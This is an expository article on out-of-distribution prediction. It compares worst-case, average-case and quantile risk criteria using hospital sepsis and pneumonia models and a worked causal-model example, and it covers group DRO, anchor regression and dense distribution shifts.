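# Worst-case, average-case and quantile criteria for out-of-distribution prediction

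## The problem of predicting in a new domain

Out-of-distribution prediction is the use of a predictor on data from a different source than its training data. Standard machine learning theory covers the easier case where training examples and later examples are independent draws from one probability distribution. Accuracy on a held-back part of the data is then a fair estimate of accuracy in use. Many predictors, however, are used on data from a new source right away. For example, a hospital buys a model that a software company built from other hospitals' records, or an ecologist runs an animal classifier on pictures from a camera in a new valley. Researchers in domain generalization study such cases. They start with data from several sources and look for a predictor that does well on a further source, from which they have no data yet. They disagree about what "does well" should mean, and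 the different meanings lead to different predictors.

### One sepsis model, many hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and then offers them to its customers. In the sepsis model's documentation, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above a patient without it, so random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

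Results elsewhere were lower and uneven. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected eleven of them, covering 922,754 patients, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a pooled mean of 0.65. Nine of the eleven, including the lowest and the highest, came from hospitals in a single network. The mean describes none of these hospitals well because, by the usual statistical measure, 99.7% of the variation reflected real differences between sites rather than chance.

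Each hospital here is a *domain*, a setting with its own probability distribution over inputs X (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) and target Y (sepsis or not). A camera site or a calendar year can also be a domain, and many authors use the term "environment". A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distributions of two domains, usually a training domain and the one where the predictor is used.

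Distribution shifts between hospitals have ordinary causes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared Epic's original model with its successor at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. They suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before admission than when it begins on the ward, and hospitals see the two in different proportions. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they obtain a blood count, which the new model needs to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. The old model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so that input depends on local habits as well as on the patient.

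All four health systems had tuned the new model on their own past patients before deploying it. Such tuning is often the best remedy, but it requires local records with known outcomes, and Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. Domain generalization concerns predictors that a hospital can use before it has those records.

Two more definitions make "performance in a domain" exact. The *loss* ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The *risk* of a predictor f in domain e is its expected loss over the whole population of that domain:

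Rₑ(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from domain e.

AUROC is not a risk in this sense, because it is computed from pairs of patients and higher values are better. But the medical studies use it for the same purpose, to assign one number to each combination of predictor and hospital.

A model does not always perform worse in a new domain. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained a model of in-hospital death at each of the ten largest hospitals in a US intensive-care database and tested it at the others, using the same number of patients each time. The median AUROC at the test hospital was 0.801, and the middle half of the results lay between about 0.78 and 0.83. The distributions of patient data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, yet the median AUROC change from the training hospital to the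 test hospital was a drop of only 0.018. In at least a quarter of the comparisons, the model did better at the test hospital. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports larger losses for models of the same outcome moved from one hospital dataset to another, with AUROC falling by between 0.0645 (logistic regression) and 0.115 (a neural network).

### Why held-out data do not settle the matter

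The default way to train on several domains is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled data. A developer then tests the predictor on held-out patients from the same hospitals. This test can detect a model that has merely memorized its training cases, but it can miss a failure that appears only in another hospital.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. The network reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from recognizing the hospital. A rule that ignored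 the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861, and a second network identified the institution correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each. When tested within a single institution, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the imbalance. When 5% of the X-rays at both training institutions showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana scores are rough because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Even so, the large gain on held-out data brought no gain at the new hospital, and a developer who looked only at the two training institutions would have preferred the model that scored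 lower in Indiana.

Collecting more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because their data would not show how other hospitals differ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that a learner with no data from the test domain must assume that something stays the same between training and test. Choosing a model's settings through validation also requires assumptions, including what counts as good performance. Someone who tunes the settings on pooled held-out data assumes that the new domain resembles the training pool. Someone who instead leaves out one whole domain at a time and averages the results assumes that training and test domains come from a common source and that average performance is the goal.

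### Interventions and the causal predictor

One family of assumptions is causal. An ordinary statistical model describes a single distribution. As *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) explains, a causal model also specifies in advance how the system behaves when someone manipulates part of it. The version needed here is the *structural causal model*, which has one assignment per variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and an independent noise term. An *intervention* changes one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged. Every intervention produces a new distribution, and hence a new domain.

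The following small model, which Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, use as a test case, will serve as the running example:

- X1 = N1, where the noise N1 has variance 1
- Y = X1 + N_Y, where the noise N_Y has variance 2
- X2 = Y + N2, where the noise N2 has variance s

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and the loss is squared error. X1 is a cause of the target Y, and X2 is an effect of it. In a hospital, Y might be the severity of a patient's illness, X1 a condition that contributes to it, and X2 a recorded effect of the illness, such as the amount of antibiotics ordered. Only s changes between domains. When s is small, treatment follows severity closely, and when s is large, treatment depends mostly on other things.

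The *causal predictor* is the best predictor that uses only the direct causes of the target. Here it predicts Y by X1 and ignores X2. Its error is N_Y, so its risk is 2 for every value of s. This holds because we assume that only s changes. In a hospital where N_Y had a larger variance, the causal predictor's risk would be higher too.

### The trade-off in numbers

Ignoring X2 is safe but wasteful, since X2 carries information about Y in every domain. To see how much, take any linear predictor β1·X1 + β2·X2. Substituting the assignments into its error gives

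(β1 + β2 − 1)·N1 + (β2 − 1)·N_Y + β2·N2.

The noise terms are independent, so the risk is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared coefficient:

(β1 + β2 − 1)² + 2(1 − β2)² + β2²·s.

Whatever weight b a learner gives to X2, setting the weight on X1 to 1 − b removes the first term, and it does so in every domain at once because that term does not contain s. Any other weight on X1 adds to the risk everywhere and gains nothing. The only linear predictors worth considering therefore have the form (1 − b)·X1 + b·X2, with risk

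R(b, s) = 2(1 − b)² + b²s.

The causal predictor is b = 0. If s is known, the best choice is b = 2/(2 + s), which gives the lowest achievable risk, 2s/(2 + s). At s = 1 the best weight is b = 2/3 and the risk is 2/3, a third of the causal predictor's risk in the same domain.

With b = 2/3, the predictor tuned for s = 1 has risk (2 + 4s)/9 in other domains. This exceeds the causal predictor's risk of 2 when s is greater than 4. More generally, a predictor tuned for s₀ has higher risk than the causal predictor when s exceeds 2s₀ + 2. The table also includes the predictor tuned for s = 4, which has b = 1/3.

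| s in the new domain | Causal predictor, b = 0 | b = 1/3 | b = 2/3 | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 3.67 | 11.33 | 1.85 |

No fixed predictor in the table has the lowest error in every domain. Predictors that are more accurate in domains where X2 is informative are less accurate in domains where it is mostly noise. Every criterion for out-of-distribution prediction is a rule for making this trade-off.

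ERM chooses the b that minimizes the average loss on the pooled training data. If each training hospital contributes the same, large enough number of patients, this loss is 2(1 − b)² + b²s̄, where s̄ is the mean of s over those hospitals. ERM therefore picks b = 2/(2 + s̄), which is 2/3 if every training hospital has s = 1.

Data from such hospitals could not show whether that choice is dangerous, because a second causal model fits the same records equally well. In this model X1 has variance 1, X2 is X1 plus noise of variance 3, and Y is X1/3 + 2·X2/3 plus noise of variance 2/3. Both models give the three variables the same joint distribution. But in the second model X2 is a cause of Y, so the causal predictor is the one with b = 2/3, and its risk stays at 2/3 however much noise an intervention adds to X2. In the first model the same intervention can raise that predictor's risk without limit.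 Jakobsen's thesis makes the general point that nobody can infer causal relations from observational data without accepting some assumptions that the data cannot refute. Training hospitals with different values of s would distinguish the two models, since the relation between Y and the two features would change between hospitals in the first model and stay fixed in the second, but they would not show which values of s will occur in future.

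### The distribution over domains and the distribution of risk

One way to connect past and future domains is to assume that both are drawn from the same *distribution over domains*, which Eastwood and colleagues call Q. In medicine, Q could be a distribution over hospitals, or over the changes that a hospital might undergo. In their version of the running example, Eastwood and colleagues drew the noise scale of X2 separately for each of 1,000 domains from a log-normal distribution, so most domains had a noise scale near the typical value and a few had one far above it.

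Real domains are seldom independent draws. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals are not, because they share funders and service providers. To bring practice closer to the assumption, they propose choosing 100 US hospitals at random, labeling data from all of them, training on those data, and deploying across the country. The published tests of the Epic model are much further from a random sample. Of the eleven results that Patel and colleagues collected, two come from the University of Michigan at different times and nine come from one network, and unfavorable results may never have been published.

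Given a law Q, the risk of a fixed predictor is random because it depends on which domain is drawn. The distribution of this risk is the predictor's *risk distribution*. In the running example, R(b, s) is linear in s, so the risk distribution for weight b is the distribution of s scaled by b² and shifted by 2(1 − b)². A larger b lowers the low end and extends the high end. At b = 0, the risk is 2 in every domain, so the distribution is a single point.

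A risk distribution describes how risk varies between domains, but not how loss varies between samples within a domain. The causal predictor has the same risk in every hospital, yet its squared errors on individual patients vary widely. In each hospital they have mean 2 and standard deviation 2.8, and about one patient in twenty has a squared error above 7.7. A guarantee about risk therefore protects against a high average loss in a hospital, but not against large errors on individual patients. Some of the formulas below are also applied to individual losses, where they describe variation between samples instead of domains, and the literature does not always distinguish the two uses.

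Choosing a predictor requires comparing whole distributions. A criterion makes them comparable by reducing each to one number, which the learner then tries to minimize.

- Average risk is the mean of the risk distribution, so a bad domain counts in proportion to its probability and its risk.
- Worst-case risk is the highest risk over a stated set of domains. If that set includes every s, any b other than 0 has unbounded risk, which is why this criterion selects the causal predictor.
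- Quantile risk at level α is the level that the risk stays at or below in a share α of domains. With α = 0.9, what happens in the worst tenth has no influence on the number.
- The superquantile at level α, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean risk over the worst 1 − α share of domains, so the depth of the tail counts too.
- Tilted risk is (1/t)·log E[exp(t·R)], where R is the risk in a random domain. It is close to the mean for t near 0 and approaches the maximum as t grows.
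- Worst-case regret first subtracts from the risk in each domain the lowest risk that any allowed predictor could achieve there, and then takes the maximum. The causal predictor has a regret of 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 at s = 1, and almost none where s is very large.

Worst-case risk and worst-case regret only require deciding which domains count as possible. The other four criteria also require probabilities for those domains, or enough training domains to estimate the part of the risk distribution that each criterion uses.

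## The case for minimizing worst-case risk

A vendor with data from three hospitals cannot estimate how many of the next thousand will order antibiotics for reasons that have little to do with how ill the patient is. In the running example, the vendor has no probabilities for large values of s. It can still apply the *minimax rule*. It lists the domains it considers possible, as a set E, and chooses the predictor whose highest risk over that set is lowest:

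minimize over f: max over e in E of Rₑ(f).

The predictor's risk in any new hospital that belongs to E is guaranteed to be at or below this minimum, whether such hospitals are common or rare.

### Choosing without odds

Abraham Wald brought the minimax criterion into statistics. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, an online biography, traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of one decision problem. A statistician picks a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world, and each rule has some expected loss, or risk, in each state. In out-of-distribution prediction, the states are domains. Wald also proved that, under certain conditions, a minimax rule has the same risk in every state, as the causal predictor in the running example does.

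Under the minimax rule, the vendor's choice of predictor doesn't depend on made-up probabilities for future hospitals. The rule also suits cases in which some failures are intolerable. An average lets small gains in ninety-nine hospitals offset a disaster in the hundredth, even though that hospital's patients don't benefit from those gains. If an adversary picks the shift, the vendor should expect the worst case.

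Caution of this kind is also a consistent way to choose. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people do not mind which color they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability for red in the second urn explains this, because at least one color would have a probability of one half or more, and betting on it would be at least as good as betting on the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* explains such choices with a set of probability distributions, or priors. The classical independence axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a constant outcome. Anyone who satisfies this and their other axioms chooses as if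 they judged each option by its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set.

If utility is the negative of loss and the set of priors contains every distribution over E, the lowest expected utility is that of the worst domain, and the rule becomes minimax risk. The theorem is therefore an argument against calling the minimax rule irrational. It does not determine which priors a vendor should include, and a smaller set gives a less cautious rule.

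### Why the causal predictor is optimal

For one large set of domains, the minimax predictor is the causal one. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a version of this for squared error in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They assume that, given some subset of the features, the target Y has the same distribution in every training domain and in the new domain. If domains differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, the direct causes of Y form such a subset. The set E then contains every distribution that keeps this conditional distribution, apart from a technical condition on densities, and the remaining features may behave in any way. Under these assumptions, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the one that predicts the mean of Y given the chosen subset.

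The proof starts with any rival predictor and any domain in E. It constructs a second domain in which the causes and Y behave exactly as before, while the other features keep their overall distribution but become independent of the causes and of Y. This second domain also belongs to E, since the relation between Y and its causes has not changed. The other features carry no information about Y in this domain, so the rival's risk there is at least as high as the causal predictor's. The causal predictor's risk is the same in both domains. Since the first domain could be any domain in E, the rival's worst-case risk over E is at least as high as the causal predictor's.

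This can happen in two ways in the running example. First, s can grow. Even a weight as small as b = 0.1 gives a risk above 2 once s passes 38, and the risk then rises without limit. Second, X2 can become independent of X1 and Y, which raises the risk even without extreme values. This could happen if a new hospital gives antibiotics by a fixed rota, or if a software fault fills the column with other patients' records. If X2 then has variance v, the risk of weight b is 2 + b²(1 + v), which exceeds 2 for every b other than 0. In the training hospitals with s = 1, X2 has variance 4. If it has the same variance in the new hospital, the column looks normal on its own, but the predictor with b = 2/3 has a risk of 4.2 there, compared with 0.67 in training.

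Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, show that one such domain is enough. They allow hidden variables that affect both the features and Y, and split the risk of any predictor g into three parts. Let f be the causal function and ξ the part of Y that it leaves unexplained. Then

risk of g = E[(f − g)²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E[ξ·(f − g)].

In the running example these terms are b²(2 + s), 2 and −4b. The middle term is the causal predictor's risk, which no intervention on the features changes. The last term is the reduction in risk from using an effect of Y, and only this term can bring the total below 2. An intervention that makes the features independent of the hidden variables sets the last term to zero. If E contains at least one such intervention, the causal function is a minimax solution. Christiansen and colleagues prove the same result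 for linear predictors when interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction.

These results depend on the mechanism for Y staying fixed. A developer can test whether the relation between Y and a subset of features is the same in all training hospitals, but can only assume that it will hold in the next one, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call a strong assumption. When the assumption fails, the causal predictor loses its advantage. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the shift affects a hidden common cause of the feature and the target. In that example, predicting with the true causal coefficient gave a larger error than ordinary least squares at every shift strength tested.

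### The set of domains decides the answer

Suppose the vendor knows that s never exceeds some bound S, and that X2 always remains an effect of Y. For any given b the risk rises with s, so the worst domain has s = S. The minimax weight is therefore the best weight for that domain, b = 2/(2 + S), which guarantees a risk of at most 2S/(2 + S). For any finite S, the resulting predictor is not the causal predictor.

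| Bound S | Minimax weight b | Guaranteed risk for s ≤ S | Risk at s = 1 | Worse than causal predictor when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | s > 4 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | s > 10 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.42 | s > 22 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 1.85 | 1.72 | s > 52 |
| none | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | never |

The rows all apply the same rule and differ only in what the vendor thinks can happen. The risk in an ordinary hospital with s = 1 ranges from 0.67 to 2 across the rows.

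Knowing which relations are stable is also not enough to identify the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, studied predictors built from the stable parts of a causal model. They give a condition on the causal graph under which a predictor should use all the stable information. They also give an example where the condition fails and a predictor that uses only some of the stable information has a lower worst-case risk. To choose which stable information to use, they estimate the worst-case risk over the possible interventions on the unstable mechanisms.

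### Mixtures of the training domains

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) takes E from the data by assuming that the new domain will be a mixture of the training domains, in unknown proportions. With m training domains P₁, …, P_m, the set E contains every distribution q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The risk in a mixture is the weighted average of the risks in its parts, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A single training domain is therefore always a worst case, and the learner only has to minimize the highest risk among the m training domains.

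When the training hospitals have s = 1, 2 and 4, ERM chooses b = 0.46. Group DRO chooses b = 0.33, the best weight for the hospital at s = 4, which keeps the risk at or below 1.33 for any mixture of patients from the three hospitals. One very noisy domain can determine the whole solution, as it does here, and worst-case regret addresses this problem.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, chose mixtures of groups because broader sets, such as all distributions within some distance of the training data, can make a model guard against implausible cases. They also found that group DRO can fail to help large neural networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. The training loss is then near zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce, even if the network does badly on new examples from a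 small group. The method gave consistent gains only when they stopped training early or penalized large weights heavily.

The guarantee covers little beyond mixtures of the training domains in new proportions. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) describes one extension. If the inputs have the same distribution and the noise in Y has the same variance in every domain, the guarantee also covers domains whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones. The method can still fail on a domain whose regression function is not such an average.

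In an experiment by Eastwood and colleagues with colored handwritten digits, the task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones. A red digit had an 80% chance of being low in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain, so the test domain could not be a mixture of the training domains. Group DRO reached 29.0% accuracy on the test domain and ERM 27.9%, while a network trained on gray digits, which had to rely on shape, reached 72.1%.

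### Bounded shifts

*Anchor regression* extends the set beyond the training domains, but only by a limited distance. It uses a variable A, the anchor, which affects the system without being affected by it. The anchor could be the hospital or the year, and the learner needs it only during training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues divide a linear predictor's error into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the remainder. If A is a hospital label, the predictable part is the mean error in each hospital. The objective weights the two parts differently:

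E[(remainder)²] + γ·E[(part predictable from A)²].

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 differences in mean error between hospitals have no effect on the fit, and increasing γ pushes those differences towards zero. If A affects Y only through the features, and moves them in enough different ways, the method approaches the causal predictor as γ grows.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this penalized average equals a worst-case risk, namely the highest squared error over all shifts that move the variables in the same directions as A did in training, by up to √γ times as much. So γ sets the size of E, and the data determine its shape. Because A may affect Y or a hidden variable directly, E can include shifts that the theorems on causal predictors rule out. The limit for large γ may then not be the causal predictor.

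A small change to the running example shows how γ works. Let each hospital add its own constant to X2, because some order more antibiotics for everyone. Suppose these constants have mean 0 and variance 1 across the training hospitals, and the noise variance s is 1 everywhere. The objective is then

2(1 − b)² + b²(1 + γ),

and its minimum is at b = 2/(3 + γ). Least squares gives b = 1/2, and γ = 5 gives b = 1/4. In a hospital whose constant is 0, least squares has a risk of 0.75, anchor regression with γ = 5 has 1.19, and the causal predictor has 2. In a hospital whose constant is √5, about 2.2 times the typical size in training, the risks are 2.0, 1.5 and 2.

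Econometricians had used the same formula since the 1950s to estimate causal effects, under the name K-class estimators. Jakobsen noticed the connection, and his thesis includes a proof that K-class estimators also minimize worst-case risk under bounded interventions.

### The price in ordinary domains

Critics mostly object that worst-case methods have higher risk than necessary when nothing unusual happens. Eastwood and colleagues argue that these methods tend to produce overly conservative predictors, because the outcomes they guard against are unlikely in practice. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the same objection to causal predictors, since real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large. In the running example, a vendor who uses the causal predictor in hospitals that all have s near 1 accepts three times the necessary risk without any benefit.

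One reply is that minimizing worst-case risk over a smaller set of distributions lowers average accuracy less. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, while group DRO with early stopping reached 91.8% on average and 88.3% on the worst group. On a language task, sorting pairs of sentences by whether one contradicts the other, the same change lowered the average from 82.5% to 81.4% and raised the worst group from 65.7% to 77.7%. These trade-offs are good for anyone who cares about the small groups. However, the test data contained the same groups as the training data, so the results do not show how much protecting against unfamiliar domains would lower average accuracy.

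Another reply is that the cautious predictor sometimes does better on average as well. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyze a model in which the non-causal feature is c·Y plus noise, and the coefficient c varies randomly between domains. If c has mean zero, so that the feature rises with Y in some domains and falls with it in others, the predictor that ignores the feature has an average risk at least as low as that of least squares on the pooled data. The same holds for any other mean if c varies enough. This reply doesn't extend to the running example, where X2 always rises with Y, so some positive weight on X2 lowers the average risk whenever the mean of s is finite.

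The remaining defense is that accepting the extra risk is a form of insurance. With S = 10 instead of S = 1, the vendor accepts a risk of 1.42 instead of 0.67 in hospitals with s = 1, and lowers the risk at s = 10 from 4.67 to 1.67. That may be reason enough to choose S = 10 if losses above some level are intolerable. Otherwise, the choice depends on how often s is large, which the minimax rule does not take into account. The objection that the rule is too conservative is therefore strong for the unrestricted set but weaker for a carefully chosen one.

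### Domains that nobody can guard against

A more basic difficulty is that no predictor can do well in every conceivable domain. For example, we can imagine a hospital where symptoms that indicated a disease in training indicate its absence. Eastwood and colleagues point out that, without restrictions on how domains may differ, a learner cannot solve the worst-case problem from a finite number of training domains.

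Even when interventions affect only the features, the minimax predictor can be impossible to learn from the training data. Christiansen and colleagues construct a family of causal models that produce identical training data but differ in the scale of a hidden variable. The interventions set the feature equal to a multiple of that hidden variable. The minimax predictor differs from model to model, so no learner can be sure of coming close to it. For any coefficient except the causal one, the worst-case risk can exceed the best achievable value by an arbitrarily large amount.

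Input values outside the training range also cause problems. When a hospital admits patients older than any in the training data, many causal functions that fit those data equally well give different predictions for the new patients. Christiansen and colleagues show that a guarantee then requires a strong assumption about the function's shape, for instance that it continues in a straight line beyond the observed range.

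Defenders of the rule can accept this, because their guarantee only ever covered a stated set of domains. Other criteria also need assumptions about the new domain, such as a known or shared distribution over domains. An advantage of the worst-case assumption is that people who know the domain can examine it. A doctor can judge whether a hospital might change how it orders antibiotics while the course of the disease stays the same, but is less likely to know what share of hospitals will do so. The name "worst case" is still misleading, because the guarantee covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

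### Where the bound comes from

If the set of interventions is a matter of choice, that choice also determines the minimax predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that a set that is too small gives poor protection and one that is too large gives needlessly cautious predictions. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a minimax predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal predictor's as long as the real interventions all belong to the assumed set. It can be higher when some of them do not. A vendor that uses a minimax predictor instead of the causal one is therefore relying on its list of interventions being complete.

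Some errors in the list matter more than others. In the running example, a vendor who plans for s ≤ S still does better than the causal predictor until s is more than twice the bound (see the last column of the table). That margin covers errors about the size of S, but not errors about what can change. If a hospital breaks the link between X2 and Y altogether, every b other than 0 is worse than the causal predictor, and a larger S reduces the damage without eliminating it.

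The choice of set is less arbitrary when the training domains determine it. Group DRO doesn't require choosing a bound, though someone must still decide how to divide the data into groups. Anchor regression takes the directions of the shifts from the data but leaves their size, γ, to the user. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show how to interpret γ when all the variables are Gaussian and there is a single anchor. Each value of the anchor then has its own mean squared error, and setting γ to 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile of that error over the anchor's distribution. This gives the user a principled bound, but it assumes that future values of the anchor follow the same distribution as past ones. A user who accepts that assumption has odds for future shifts, whereas the argument for minimizing worst-case risk began from not having them.

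## The case for minimizing average risk

A vendor that does have odds for future shifts can use them. Suppose that future hospitals come from the same distribution over domains, Q, as the training hospitals. The vendor can then choose the predictor with the lowest expected risk in a new hospital:

minimize over f: E[ Rₑ(f) ], with e drawn from Q.

In the running example, only the mean of s matters. The best weight is b = 2/(2 + E[s]), which is ERM's formula with the mean taken over Q instead of over the training hospitals.

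### What many deployments cost

Suppose s is 1 in nine hospitals out of ten and 31 in the tenth. The mean of s is 4, so the vendor picks b = 1/3. The risk is then 1.00 in an ordinary hospital, 4.33 in a noisy one and 1.33 on average, compared with 2 everywhere for the causal predictor. A vendor with one customer may draw the noisy hospital. With 100 independently drawn customers, the average risk across them has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it will almost certainly stay well below 2. If the vendor's costs are proportional to total loss, its cost per hospital will be very nearly proportional to the expected risk. This argument holds only if the hospitals vary independently. If a national guideline changed antibiotic orders everywhere at once, the average risk across 100 hospitals would vary almost as much as the risk in a single hospital.

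Expected-utility theory extends the argument to a single deployment. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who knows the probabilities and satisfies a few axioms of consistent choice acts as if they maximized expected utility. The minimax rule violates one of these, the independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened to allow for unknown probabilities. If one predictor does better than another in every hospital, the rule ranks it higher, but adding a very rare kind of hospital where both do equally badly, and worse than anywhere else, makes the rule rank them equally.

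However, the theorem is about utility, so it supports minimizing average risk only if the harm in each hospital is proportional to the risk there.

### When pooled training is enough

Blanchard, Lee and Scott stated the problem in this form in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). They applied it to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. Pathologists pick out the cells they need, such as lymphocytes, by hand for every patient. Blanchard and his coauthors treated each patient as a domain, assumed that past and future patients come from one distribution over domains, and aimed to minimize the expected loss on a new patient's cells. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2021), Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues trace the idea of a distribution over tasks to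 earlier work by Baxter. They credit the term "domain generalization" to a 2013 paper by Muandet and colleagues, who built on the 2011 work by extracting features that help predictions carry over to new domains.

The 2011 method gives the predictor both the cell's measurements and the whole unlabeled sample that contains the cell, so the predictor can adapt to each patient without any labels. In the running example, where X2 has variance 3 + s, a predictor could learn s from a hospital's unlabeled records and set b = 2/(2 + s) for that hospital. With the same mix of ordinary and noisy hospitals, this would lower the average risk from 1.33 to 0.79, the lowest achievable. Blanchard and colleagues note that domain generalization methods do no better than pooling all the data when the inputs' distribution carries no information about how the target depends on them. The original experiment was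 close to that case. After training on 10 people and testing on 25 others, the adaptive method mislabeled 2.29% of cells and pooling mislabeled 2.32%.

If every hospital must use the same predictor, ERM already minimizes the average training risk, provided that each hospital contributes the same number of patients. Otherwise larger hospitals count for more. With training hospitals at s = 1, 2 and 4, ERM's weight rises from 0.46 to 0.59 if the first hospital supplies 80% of the patients and the others 10% each. The vendor can correct this by weighting each patient by the inverse of the number of patients from their hospital. It should not do so if it cares about the average patient and expects its future customers to have the same mix of sizes.

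Average risk is also easier to learn than worst-case risk. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for a suitable class of predictors, the average training loss approaches the expected loss in a new domain as the number of training domains N grows. The domains may differ in any way, provided they are all drawn independently from one distribution, which may not be true of real hospitals. Here N is the number of hospitals, and adding patients at each one does not make up for having few hospitals. One term in their 2021 bound is B·√(log(1/δ)/(2N)), where B is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05 this term is 0.39·B for 10 domains and 0.04·B for 1,000. The bound therefore guarantees very little with ten hospitals, although such bounds are pessimistic because they hold for every possible Q.

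### Many small random shifts

The argument so far works for any Q. A more specific model of how domains differ strengthens the case for averaging. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025) study *dense* shifts, in which many small, random changes affect every part of the distribution. Their example is a set of laboratories that all follow the same research protocol but still deviate from it in many unintended ways. They contrast dense shifts with sparse ones, which leave part of the system unchanged, as causal methods assume.

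A dense shift modifies a reference distribution over inputs and target together. We divide the space of possible cases into m bins of equal probability and draw an independent positive random weight W, with mean 1, for each bin. We then multiply each bin's probability by its weight and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With four bins and weights 1.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.9, the probabilities change from 0.25 each to 0.325, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.225. The relative probabilities of cases within a bin stay the same. A real application would use a very large number of bins.

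Now take any quantity φ that has a finite variance, such as a patient's age or a predictor's squared error. Its mean in the shifted domain differs from its mean in the reference domain by a sum of many small independent contributions, one from each bin. By the same reasoning as in the ordinary central limit theorem, the difference is approximately normal:

mean of φ in the new domain − mean of φ in the reference ≈ Normal(0, δ²·Var(φ)), where δ² = Var(W)/m.

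Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this result the distributional central limit theorem. The same δ² (unrelated to the δ in Blanchard's bound) sets the size of the shift for every φ, so a vendor can estimate δ² from inputs alone and apply it to outcomes that nobody has observed yet.

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) also accounts for sampling error. The mean of φ over n patients from a shifted hospital has a variance of about (1/n + δ²)·Var(φ). If δ² = 0.001, a million records from one hospital estimate the mean about as precisely as 1,000 records from the reference distribution. More records from the same hospital barely help, but records from other hospitals do, because independent random shifts partly cancel.

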